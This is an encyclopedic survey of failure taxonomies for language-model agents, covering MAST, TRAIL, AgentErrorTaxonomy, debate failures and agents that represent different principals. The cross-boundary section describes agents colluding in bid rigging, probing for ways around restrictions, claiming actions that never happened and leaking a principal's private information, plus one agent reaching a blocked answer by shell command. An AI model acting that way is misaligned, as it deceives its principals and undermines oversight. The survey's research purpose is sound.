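# Taxonomies of failure modes in language-model agents

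## What a failure taxonomy labels and how one is built

A failure taxonomy for language-model agents is a fixed list of named ways in which an agent's run goes wrong, with rules for deciding which name applies. Each name stands for a failure mode, a pattern that recurs across runs. Most such lists date from 2025 and 2026, after companies had begun to sell agents that browse the web, write code and handle customers' orders. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, one of the best known, which is based on runs of seven systems in which several agents work together. Other lists come from software engineers who sort bug reports and from company security teams. Developers need these lists because, when many runs fail, they cannot tell from a score what to repair first.

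### Agents, harnesses and traces

A language model by itself turns an input text into an output text. An agent runs the model in a loop, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. At each step, the model writes a completion that revises a plan, takes an action or prepares an answer. The completion usually contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program or service, with a name and arguments. The agent adds the call's result or error message to the input for the next step, and the loop repeats until a stop condition ends the run. Runs range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

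The model in an agent only requests actions. Separate software, called the harness, executes them, keeps the history and decides when to stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires an agent harness to have a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, active management of what enters and leaves the model's input, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions, such as a step limit or an automatic check. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds recovery from failures to the harness's duties. Testers also use "harness" for the software that runs an agent through a benchmark and grades it. De Macedo distinguishes the two by timing, since the agent harness acts during the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and harness together.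 Either one may be at fault when a run fails.

A trace is the full record of one run's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Each numbered entry in the trace is a step, usually one message or one tool call. A multi-agent system is a group of agents with separate roles that exchange messages to do one task, and its trace includes those messages.

### The shirt-exchange run

In the following invented run, a planner agent for an online shop talks to customers and assigns work, and a worker agent operates the shop's tools. The trace has ten steps.

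1. A customer asks to swap a medium shirt for a large, but only if the price is the same.
2. The planner tells the worker to exchange the medium for a large. Its message omits the price condition.
3. The worker queries the stock tool for the large.
4. The tool returns its answer: the large is in stock and costs 5 dollars more.
5. The worker notes "same price".
6. The worker calls the exchange tool but leaves out a required argument. The call fails.
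7. The worker repeats the call unchanged, and it fails again.
8. The worker adds the missing argument. The exchange goes through, and nobody can undo it.
9. The worker reports success to the planner.
10. The planner confirms the exchange to the customer without checking.

Real traces contain similar episodes. One comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in which a simulated customer asks an agent for help with shop orders. The shop allows only one exchange per order, but the agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, exchanged one item first and never told the customer about the rule.

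### What a success rate leaves out

Most benchmarks check the state of the world at the end of a run, not the agent's account of it, and report the share of runs that pass. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The shirt exchange scores zero by that standard, and so does a run that crashes at step 3 and leaves the order untouched. Kirgis and colleagues compare two coding agents, one that fails through a small syntax error and another that deletes an entire Git branch, a line of a project's saved work. Both receive the same score, although their failures carry different risks.

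Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, argues that a 75% accuracy score doesn't show whether a model's failures in the other 25% of cases are random or systematic, recoverable or catastrophic. To find out, Roig read 900 traces by hand, 30 for each of three models in each of ten scenarios.

Equal scores can also call for different repairs. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The agent has to recover a hidden string called the flag. A run that identifies the program's core algorithm but stalls one step before the solution gets the same zero as a run that never managed to read the file. Benkraouda and colleagues therefore score how far each run advanced through eight stages.

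Some recorded failures are caused by the test rather than the model. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. A taxonomy that classified the original failures by what the model did wrong would have blamed it for many that it didn't cause.

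The same agent can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on another. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested agents on scientific codebases, and 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within the first three attempts. A taxonomy built from one run per task therefore includes a failure only if the agent happened to fail on that run.

### Which unit, and how many labels

Anyone building a failure taxonomy must decide what to label. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, label whole runs, which are 3,211 failed debates among agents. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, mark every failing step, then categorize the run by one of them, the critical step. *Aegis* (2025), which studies how agents fail when interacting with software environments, counts only the first subtask that goes wrong and ignores slips, such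 as a mistyped command, that the agent corrects without harming the result.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) draws on public GitHub issues and proposed code changes. Much of this material lacked complete traces, so the paper's unit is the "failure episode", a fragment of evidence that describes one failure. The choice of unit changes the count. The 467 GitHub items yielded 1,196 episodes, and 301 of the items held more than one. The shirt exchange would give one record if the unit were a whole run and up to ten if it were a step. A collection of complaints would record whatever the customer noticed, most likely the 5 dollars.

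Labelling only failed runs can hide which errors are more common in failures than in successes. For comparison, Pitre and colleagues drew 500 successful debates and had annotators label them without knowing the outcome. Of these debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates, so their frequency among failures doesn't help explain why debates fail. Persistent wrong framing, where the group keeps to a mistaken reading of the question, occurred in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones.

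The next decision is whether a run gets one label or every label that applies. Barke and colleagues allow exactly one, so their percentages are shares of runs. Pitre and colleagues allow several, because a debate may begin with misused evidence, continue with weak dissent and end in premature agreement. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), on agents that repair reported software bugs, combines the two approaches by having annotators assign one or more failure modes and name the step at which the decisive failure emerged.

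When a run can have several labels, percentages are easy to misread. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, divides the number of labels in each category by the total number of labels. If ten runs fail, all with a wrong choice of tool and five also with a timeout, there are fifteen labels. Timeouts make up 33% of the labels but occurred in half of the runs, and wrong tool choices make up 67% of the labels but occurred in every run. These percentages aren't comparable with those from a single-label scheme, even if the category names match.

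### What happened, or why: fault, error and failure

A label can name the symptom, which is the failure an observer sees, or the root cause, which is the earlier event or condition that produced it. Symptoms are easier to record. *UniACE* identifies timeouts, exceeded step limits and overflowing inputs mainly from explicit signals that the software emits while it runs. But symptoms explain little, and *ScienceIDE* warns, with reference to its own counts, that how a run ended cannot establish why the agent stopped.

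Li and colleagues record the party responsible for a failure separately from its type, the stage of the run and the ability involved, because failures that look much the same can need different repairs. When a tool call fails, for example, the repair concerns the agent if it invented a wrong argument, and the interface if the request was valid but the outside service was down. Both need work if the service sent a malformed reply and the agent never checks replies.

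Engineers of dependable computers had faced this problem long before. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) refined a vocabulary that dates back to a 1980 committee. That vocabulary is based on the idea of service, which is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it.

- A *failure* is an event: the service that the system delivers departs from correct service.
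- An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

In an invented example, a developer types a wrong tax rate into a file that an agent consults. This fault lies dormant until an order needs that rate and the agent computes a wrong total. The wrong total in the agent's history is an error, and the service fails when the shop charges the customer that amount. The error would have disappeared without a failure if the customer had cancelled first, and a second check of the total could also have caught it. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system, which fits the mistakes in Pitre's successful debates.

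In their account, a system can also fail while complying with its specification, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The chain also repeats across components, because the failure of one part is a fault for the part that relies on it. If one agent passes a false report to another, the event is a failure of the first agent and an external fault for the second. Whether to call it a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

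Writers on agents use these terms more loosely. Barke and colleagues count every step that brings the agent no closer to the right result as a failure, even if the agent later recovers. Avižienis and colleagues would call many of these steps errors, as Pitre and colleagues do. Because a cause is "adjudged", readers of a trace have to judge what it is, and two readers may disagree. Builders of taxonomies therefore report how well their annotators agree, often as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance.

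### Where the categories come from

Researchers may choose a taxonomy's categories before reading any traces. Benkraouda and colleagues took their eight stages from observational studies of human reverse engineers. The stages run from a first look at the file to recovering the flag, and the same stages apply to every run. But an agent may fail in a way that no human analyst does, and the list has no category for that failure.

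Roig read traces without predefined categories, noted patterns as he saw them, and checked whether they recurred in other models. He ended up with four patterns, including acting without checking first (for instance, guessing a database's column names) and replacing a missing item with a plausible substitute.

Other taxonomies set the broad categories first and derive the finer labels from data. Pitre and colleagues fixed six broad categories and had language models propose the finer labels from the corpus. They clustered the observations that fit nowhere and treated the clusters as candidates for new labels. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) sets three axes based on where the remedy would go (the harness, an agent's role, or knowledge of the subject) and generates the individual codes from each system's traces.

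Researchers who derive their categories from the data mostly follow grounded theory, a method the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in the 1960s for building theories from observations. Barke and colleagues report each stage of the method.

In the first stage, open coding, three annotators independently read traces step by step and wrote a memo at every failure. Each memo recorded the step number, a reason, and an open code. An open code is a short, concrete description tied to the trace, such as "queried a column that does not exist" or "opened a file it had not looked for".

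As they worked, the annotators compared each new code with the existing ones, reusing an old code where it fitted and writing a new definition where none did. From time to time they merged related codes into broader categories, so the two codes above might end up under "acts on an unchecked guess". Li and colleagues' explicit rules are to merge labels that refer to the same mechanism, split failures that look alike but differ in cause, diagnostic signal or remedy, and keep a category only if it helps with diagnosis or engineering.

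Annotators stop open coding at saturation, when new traces no longer bring new kinds of failure. They then freeze the definitions and switch to closed coding, in which they may only apply the existing list. Barke and colleagues recoded their earlier traces this way. They also coded 45 runs from other groups' collections entirely under the frozen list, to check that the categories also fit systems not used to develop them.

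Saturation holds only for the kind of trace that the annotators read. Barke and colleagues found that a block by a safety policy or an access restriction was the root cause in 20.5% of failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system for web and file tasks, but in none of the failed *τ-bench* runs. Annotators who had read only those *τ-bench* runs could have reached saturation without needing that category. Li and colleagues drew their first codebook from 397 failures described in research papers and then tried it on the GitHub episodes. Badly formatted input accounts for 65 of those episodes but none of the 397 failures.

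The method is also slow. Barke and colleagues spent 20 to 24 minutes on an average trace and 62.5 hours on all 170. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), a study of agents that write research reports, uses five language models for the open coding instead. Each model codes the material independently, and a second round combines the results into one codebook of names and definitions. The models' codes may contain duplicates and outliers, so they still have to be compared and merged.

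## Design, coordination and verification errors in multi-agent systems

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 modes in three groups, which cover errors in system design, coordination between agents and verification of their work. Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in April 2025 and revised it that October. Later schemes mostly reuse its labels or describe failures they miss.

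### From 150 traces to 1,642

The Berkeley group used grounded theory, with six experts reading more than 150 traces from five multi-agent systems. In HyperAgent, a planner directs other agents that search, edit and run code to fix bugs. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. A system built on the AppWorld benchmark gives each agent one simulated app to operate, such as an email or music service. AG2 is a general toolkit, used here for school maths problems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours annotating them.

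Three annotators then tried the draft list on small samples of traces. Where they disagreed, they reworded, split, merged or deleted failure modes, and they ended with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. The group held out two more systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus, to check later whether the definitions fitted unfamiliar traces.

The group gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions with examples so that it could label more traces than people could read, at an average cost of about $1.80 per trace. The April version covered a little over 200 traces and the October version covered 1,642. Most of the published percentages are therefore based on o1's labels rather than the experts'.

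### The 14 modes

The table shortens the October definitions. The figures are shares of all labels, not of runs.

| Mode | Definition | April 2025 (%) | October 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. System design issues** | | **41.77** | **44.2** |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | Breaks a stated requirement or constraint of the task | 10.98 | 11.8 |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | Steps outside its assigned role, for instance by acting as another agent | 0.50 | 1.5 |
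| 1.3 Step repetition | Needlessly repeats steps that are already complete | 17.14 | 15.7 |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Loses recent history and falls back to an earlier state | 3.33 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Doesn't recognise when the interaction should end | 9.82 | 12.4 |
| **2. Inter-agent misalignment** | | **36.94** | **32.3** |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | Restarts a dialogue without good reason | 2.33 | 2.2 |
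| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | Acts on unclear or incomplete data instead of asking | 11.65 | 6.8 |
| 2.3 Task derailment | Drifts away from the objective | 7.15 | 7.4 |
| 2.4 Information withholding | Keeps back information that could change another agent's decision | 1.66 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | Disregards what another agent contributed | 0.17 | 1.9 |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | Acts differently from what its own reasoning concluded | 13.98 | 13.2 |
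| **3. Task verification** | | **21.30** | **23.5** |
| 3.1 Premature termination | Ends before the agents have met the objective or exchanged what they need | 7.82 | 6.2 |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Skips all or part of the check on the result | 6.82 | 8.2 |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | Checks, but inadequately | 6.66 | 9.1 |

Each group also corresponds to the stage at which its root cause typically arises. Design issues come from decisions developers made before the run, although they usually become visible during it. Misalignment arises while the agents are working, and verification failures concern the final output. A single failure mode can span more than one stage.

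Cemri and colleagues report correlations of only 0.17 to 0.32 between the groups as evidence that they are distinct. Individual modes overlap more, with correlations of up to 0.63, and the researchers warn that an automatic annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms. For example, an agent may lack a fact it needs because another agent withheld it, because the agent ignored it, or because it was lost from the agent's history.

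The modes cover only failures of correctness. The group deliberately left out inefficiency, such as an AppWorld run in which two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs from a playlist, although a single call could have returned them all.

### One excerpt from each group

The group's example of a system design failure is an AG2 run on a maths problem about ribbon and gift bows. The problem gave neither the length of the ribbon nor the size of the bows, and the assistant correctly answered that it could not be solved. The agent managing the conversation replied, "Continue. Please keep solving the problem until you need to query," and sent the same message after each further refusal. The group classifies this as mode 1.5, unaware of termination conditions.

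In the coordination example, agents were asked how many hours of work remain for a painter who needs seven hours per room and has painted 5 of 12 rooms. One agent answered 14, and another correctly answered 49. When the first agent reviewed the other's solution, it concluded that "the correct calculation should be 84 - 35 = 49", but still gave 14 as its final answer. The example is labeled "ignored other agent's input" (2.5) and "incorrect verification" (3.3).

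In the verification example, a pupil has eight known quiz scores and one forgotten score, with an average of 70. The assistant counted ten quizzes instead of nine and concluded that the forgotten score was 130, when the correct answer is 60. Neither agent checked the count, so the label is "no or incomplete verification" (3.2).

That label covers the missing check but not the miscount, for which MAST has no mode. Cemri and colleagues say that a failure should be attributed to its origin even when a verifier should have caught it, but the quiz run shows that this isn't always possible with the 14 modes. In the shirt exchange, the planner's omission of the price condition is information withholding and its unchecked confirmation is missing verification, but again no mode describes a tool call that lacks a required argument. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent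 systems, adds two groups for such cases. One covers failures of a single agent's capability, including errors in arithmetic and logic, and the other covers errors that an agent inherits from an earlier failure.

### Why disobeying the task counts as a design issue

Cemri and colleagues name four possible causes of mode 1.1: a poor division into roles and phases, a poor user prompt, a model that misunderstands the instruction, and a model that understands it but doesn't comply. Although the last two lie in the model, the group classifies the mode as a design failure because it holds that a well-designed system should infer details that a user reasonably leaves unsaid.

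Its main example is ChatDev's attempt at Wordle, a word-guessing game with a new word each day. Asked for a standard version, ChatDev wrote a program with a small fixed word list. When the researchers explicitly asked for a random new word every day and no fixed list, ChatDev again produced a fixed list, along with new bugs. The user's wording was therefore not the whole problem, but the test can't separate the effects of ChatDev's design from those of its model, since neither changed. Better evidence that design matters comes from a trial in which the researchers rewrote the agents' roles but kept the model and the user's prompt, and more tasks succeeded.

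The group's counts suggest that both the model and the system design affect how often a failure occurs. It ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on two open models, for 400 traces in all. In MetaGPT, with the same design, mode 1.1 occurred in 12 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and in 94 with the smaller CodeLlama-7B. With Qwen in both systems, mode 1.5 occurred in 94 ChatDev runs and 3 MetaGPT runs. The label "system design" thus fairly describes where a developer can intervene, but it doesn't establish what caused a particular failure.

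In April the group was called "specification issues", which suggested badly written instructions. The October name fits better because only modes 1.1 and 1.2 concern instructions. The other three concern looping, lost history and stopping. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, published in June 2026, still uses the old name and cites the April share of 41.77%.

The 14 modes stayed the same between versions, but their shares changed. Design issues and verification each rose by a little over two points, while misalignment fell by more than four, mostly because failure to ask for clarification dropped from 11.65% to 6.8%. The collection had also changed, so these shifts need not mean that the agents had. o1 found 0.53 design failures per run on grade-school maths and 1.19 on olympiad problems, with AG2 and GPT-4o held constant. Adding harder tasks to the collection would therefore be enough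 to shift the shares.

### MAST on newer models

The Berkeley traces come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older or smaller open models. Several groups have since applied the labels to traces from newer models.

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) labelled the failure modes in 310 runs where an agent using Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 or GPT-OSS-120B had to find the cause of a computer outage. The agent found on average 75.5% of the true causes with Gemini, 28.6% with Kimi and 12.4% with GPT-OSS. Gemini, the strongest model, also had the fewest failure modes per failed run, at 2.6, against 4.7 for Kimi and 5.3 for GPT-OSS. The agent lost its conversation history in 24% of GPT-OSS runs, 7% of Kimi runs and no Gemini runs.

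Step repetition, the most common mode in MAST's data, turned out to be a poor indicator of failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared successful and failed runs on the same benchmark and found it in 71% of Gemini's successes and 59% of its failures. Repeating a step can be reasonable, as when an engineer checks the same reading several times while waiting for a service to recover.

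Incorrect verification separated the two outcomes much better.

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Sebin and colleagues call this mode the strongest predictor of failure, but they list it among the modes that can also occur in successful runs. The table shows how both can be true, since half of GPT-OSS's successful runs contained a faulty check.

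These outage runs used a single agent with tools, yet reasoning-action mismatch, which MAST classifies as inter-agent misalignment, appeared in 92% of Kimi's failed runs. This mode accounts for about two fifths of that category's share in the October figures. A single agent can also derail. The 32.3% for misalignment therefore overstates how much goes wrong between agents.

The share of true coordination errors depends on how much the agents need to communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) pairs a working agent with a stronger model that gives advice, and labels the failed runs with MAST. Ignored input makes up only 1.9% of MAST's October labels, but in these runs it was a substantial failure mode on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, when the agent did not choose when to consult the advisor. It was much less prominent on τ²-bench, which tests customer service.

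### Agents that keep private state

The agents in MAST's systems share a goal, and usually a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that represent different people or organisations, called principals, such as a buyer's agent facing a seller's agent. Each agent has its own documents, credentials and instructions, and can reach the others only through messages. The researchers, most of them at Salesforce, recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from legal teamwork to auctions. They used models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

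The taxonomy groups 20 failure modes into four categories. It also places failures in three stages: before the exchange, during it, and afterwards, when the parties file records or act on the result. A mode can span several stages.

- Discovery and delegation. A *silent lead* never contacts an agent that holds material the task needs. In *wording-driven discovery*, it makes contact only if the task text names that material. *Undiscovered capability* means that an agent wrongly concludes it can't do something. *Delegation without integration* means asking for help and not using the answer. *Scope distortion* changes a constraint, such as a price ceiling, when work passes to another agent.
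- Grounding and consistency. A *misdirected request* asks another agent to analyse the asker's own material. *Filing with a request outstanding* means submitting before the reply arrives. *Confident false missing* declares a document unavailable although an uncontacted agent holds it. In an *inconsistent cross-party record*, two filings disagree that should match. *Lineage discontinuity* leaves a filed action with no clear trail back to whoever authorised it.
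- Verification. *No re-check* means never testing another agent's claim. *Filing on unchecked corroboration* treats a report of evidence as the evidence. *Detection without consequence* means noticing a contradiction and carrying on regardless. In an *undrawn conclusion*, the agent has every premise and never makes the inference.
- Conduct and fidelity. *Asserted capability* claims an action that never happened. *Private state in the conversation* discloses what the principal would keep private. *Instruction over evidence* follows a private order after contrary proof has arrived. The others are *collusion against the mechanism*, such as bid rigging; *environment probing*, a search for ways around a restriction; and *temporal-validity failure*, such as acting on a lapsed approval.

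Seven of these modes have no counterpart in MAST, according to the researchers' own mapping. Others reverse MAST's judgement. For example, MAST treats withholding information as an error, but a negotiator who conceals the principal's lowest acceptable price is serving the principal. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore judge each agent against its own principal's interest and the rules of the transaction.

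Agents seldom looked for help unless the task pointed to it. In one legal scenario, the lead agent reported that a commitment letter was "not available for review" without contacting anyone, although a listed colleague had it. Agents contacted others mostly when the task named the documents those others held.

No agent in any run fetched a source again to check another agent's factual claim. One group had to report the result of the 2026 football World Cup final, and only one of its members could reach the web. After two refused calls to its built-in tool, that agent told the others it had no access, and the group failed. In another run, an agent in the same position found the answer with a shell command.

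Outcome scores missed much of this. In a dispute over a service contract, both sides filed a matching settlement of $24,000 and passed all ten checks, but the supplier's agent had disclosed a confidential finding about the cause of an incident. A separate judge of the agent's conduct gave it 4 out of 10.

The study shows which failures can occur but does not measure how common they are. The researchers designed the scenarios to diagnose failures. Software agents did much of the tagging, and people checked the most important labels. Anthropic's models ran only in Anthropic's harness, so the effects of the model and the harness can't be fully separated. The collusion appeared only when the instructions invited it.

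### Failures inside a debate

MAST has a label for one agent ignoring another, but none for how a group's answer changes over several rounds. Pitre and colleagues built a taxonomy to describe these changes. In their debates, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise. The researchers ran 7,300 debates on eight datasets, covering subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Their corpus consists of the debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

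The six broad categories are reasoning and task understanding, communication and deliberation, consensus and decision, recovery and correction, coordination and orchestration, and tool and evidence use. They contain 24 narrower labels, some of which are divided further. The same behaviour can belong to different categories depending on its effect. For example, an answer that drifts from round to round is a consensus failure if it makes the group's agreement unstable, and a recovery failure if it pulls the group away from a correction it already had.

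Recovery failures occurred in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%. The recovery figure is less surprising given that every debate in the corpus had at least one more round for correction and still ended wrong. The comparison with successful debates is more informative. In that comparison, recovery failures occurred in 94% of failed runs and 37% of successful ones, and premature consensus occurred in 71% of failed runs and 20% of successful ones.

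In the second round, when agents first see each other's answers, reasoning errors become less frequent and consensus errors more frequent. Groups also tend to keep the answer they start with. The initial majority was wrong in about 61% of the debates, and only about a third of those groups recovered. A correct minority failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. After a group had agreed too early, its agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result in a later round as agents in comparable debates. Pitre and colleagues caution that this order of events doesn't prove that one error causes the other.

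Increasing the number of debating agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and neither did adding a hierarchy or explicit roles. Giving agents a way to retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. These results seem to weigh against the Berkeley group's emphasis on system design, but the two studies cover different kinds of work. Debating agents mostly exchange opinions on one question, while a ChatDev programmer hands code to a tester, and a badly designed handover can lose part of the work.

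## Attributing errors to planning, memory, reflection and action

MAST has no mode for a miscounted quiz or a missing argument because it mostly describes how agents are set up and how they work together. Other schemes sort a single agent's errors by function, such as remembering, planning or acting. Researchers often call these functions modules, a term that suggests a developer who knows which module failed also knows what to repair.

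### The five modules of AgentErrorTaxonomy

*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentErrorTaxonomy, which divides an agent's errors among five modules.

| Module | Error types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Hallucination, retrieval failure, over-simplification | The agent forgets which places it has visited |
| Reflection | Progress misjudgment, outcome misinterpretation | The agent wrongly assesses how far the task has advanced |
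| Planning | Inefficient planning, constraint ignorance | The agent selects an impossible action |
| Action | Format errors, parameter errors, misalignment | The agent writes an action with invalid syntax |
| System | Step limits, tool failures, environment errors | The run exceeds its maximum number of steps |

Memory errors are mistakes in what the agent carries over from earlier steps. It may recall something that never happened, forget something that did, or keep a summary that lacks a detail it needs. Reflection errors occur when the agent misjudges its progress or what its last action achieved. Unlike the others, system errors arise in the harness, the tools or the environment rather than in the text the model writes.

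The researchers also published AgentErrorBench, a set of 200 failed runs annotated by experts. Half come from ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent moves around and handles objects through text commands. Another 50 come from GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and other tools, and 50 from WebShop, a simulated online shop. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) reused the runs in *TRAJDEBUG* and reported average lengths of 60 steps for ALFWorld, 52 for WebShop and 29 for GAIA. Totals for the whole collection are therefore weighted towards household tasks, where an agent searching one cupboard after another has many chances to forget where it has looked.

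### How an early error spreads

In a hypothetical ALFWorld-style task, an agent has 60 steps to find a mug and put it on the desk.

- Step 4: The agent opens cabinet 1 and finds it empty.
- Step 15: It lists the places it has searched and leaves out cabinet 1.
- Step 16: It plans to search cabinet 1 next.
- Step 30: After several more repeated visits, it writes that the search is nearly complete, although it hasn't opened the drawers.
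- Step 60: The harness stops the run. The mug was in a drawer.

An annotator could label step 15 a retrieval failure, step 16 inefficient planning, step 30 progress misjudgment and step 60 a step limit. Each label fits its step, but together they assign one mistake to four modules. Zhu and colleagues' debugging tool, AgentDebug, therefore examines every step for errors and then looks for the critical one, which here is probably step 15. The tool turns that diagnosis into feedback for another attempt, and *AgentDebug*, a later version of the paper, reports a relative gain of 26% in task success.

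Errors can affect many more steps in long runs. *Error Trace Regression* describes a planning error at step 3 that corrupts memory and tool calls for the next fifty steps before anything visibly fails.

Most errors don't spread like this, however. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs from AgentErrorBench and Who&When, a collection of failed runs by multi-agent systems. The annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, but only one critical error in each run. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205. Another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 remained but did no harm. One of the harmless errors was a miscount of search results that no later decision relied on.

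The agents thus repaired more than half of the errors in these failed runs. A developer who started with the module that had the most errors overall could spend time on mistakes that seldom matter.

### TRAIL's categories

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) record every error they find and rate its impact. Their scheme sorts errors into three groups and 20 subtypes. They work at Patronus AI, which sells evaluation tools.

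| Group | Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hallucinations | Language-only, tool-related |
| | Information processing | Poor information retrieval, tool output misinterpretation |
| | Decision making | Incorrect problem identification, tool selection error |
| | Output generation | Formatting errors, instruction non-compliance |
| Planning and coordination | Context management | Context handling failures, resource abuse |
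| | Task management | Goal deviation, task orchestration errors |
| System execution | Configuration | Incorrect tool definition, environment setup errors |
| | API and system issues | Rate limiting, authentication errors, service errors, resource not found |
| | Resource management | Resource exhaustion, timeouts |

"Resource abuse" means needlessly repeated tool calls. "Resource exhaustion" means that the agent has used up something such as memory.

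The dataset has 148 traces and 841 errors. Annotators attached each error to a span, which is the log's record of one operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool. They also quoted the evidence, described the error and rated its impact as low, medium or high. Of the 1,987 spans, 575 contain at least one error. Locating errors this way lets a developer go straight to the faulty operation. It also lets researchers test whether automatic annotators can find the right span as well as the right category. Even the best model the group tested seldom identified both correctly.

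In 117 of the traces, a manager agent directs a search agent to answer GAIA questions, and both agents use OpenAI's o3-mini. In the other 31, a single coding agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tries to fix software bugs from SWE-bench.

Formatting errors and instruction non-compliance account for 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%. They are this common partly because of how the researchers produced the traces. To elicit more errors from the coding agent, the researchers limited the length of its output and added prompts that forced it to explore, which gave it more instructions to break.

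Frequent errors weren't always serious. Annotators rated about 44% of the output generation errors as low-impact, while hallucinations and resource management problems affected the runs more strongly. System execution errors were rare, but Deshpande and colleagues warn that a failed API (a remote service that the agent calls) can be catastrophic because agents often can't recover. High-impact errors were the largest group in the GAIA traces, where the ratings in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) add up to 270 high-impact errors, 180 medium and 120 low.

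One of TRAIL's published examples shows how a minor error can lead to a serious one. A coding agent had a text listing of a project's files and meant to print the first 20 entries. Its code went through the text one character at a time, so it printed "D", "i", "r", "e" and so on, each on its own line. The agent then wrote that the variable holding the listing didn't seem to contain file paths, and it did not investigate further. The annotators labelled the printout a low-impact formatting error and the conclusion a high-impact language-only hallucination. TRAIL has no field that links the two errors, so a count of high-impact errors would include the hallucination but not the faulty code that prompted it.

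### Reasoning, control flow and action

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, proposed a shorter scheme that sorts ten types of failure into three groups by where they appear in the trace. The reasoning group covers misleading context, missing information, overlooked information and departures from instructions. The control-flow group covers continuing after the task is complete, stopping too early and repeating steps without reason. The action group covers actions that contradict the agent's reasoning, incorrect tool calls and errors while a tool is running.

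The scheme has no group for memory or reflection. Annotators label forgetting as a reasoning error, and they usually label misjudged progress by what the agent does next, such as stopping too early. They can see a loop or an early stop in the trace, but they have to infer a misjudgment from the agent's comments about itself.

The next table applies the three schemes to the same events. TRAIL's annotators assigned the TRAIL label in the first row. The other entries are the closest fits under the published definitions.

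| Event | AgentErrorTaxonomy | TRAIL | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent announces a call to the search agent but its code only prints the task | Action: misalignment | Reasoning: tool selection error | Action: action mismatch |
| The agent overlooks a fact that is still in its input | Memory: retrieval failure | Planning and coordination: context handling failure | Reasoning: context miss |
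| The agent repeats finished steps | Planning: inefficient planning | Planning and coordination: resource abuse | Control flow: step loop |
| A tool's server is down | System: tool failure | System execution: service error | Action: execution failure |

An outage thus counts as an action failure in one scheme and a system failure in the other two. Percentages for "action" or "reasoning" errors can't be compared between schemes without first matching the subtypes.

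Bi and colleagues define action mismatch as a relation between two consecutive steps and give an explicit test for it. A language model receives the purpose stated in the reasoning step and the name and arguments of the tool that the agent called next. It then judges whether the action fits that purpose, whether the tool suits the task, and whether the call advances the task. The test detects a mismatch between reasoning and action, but it doesn't show which of them needs to be fixed.

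### Testing planning separately

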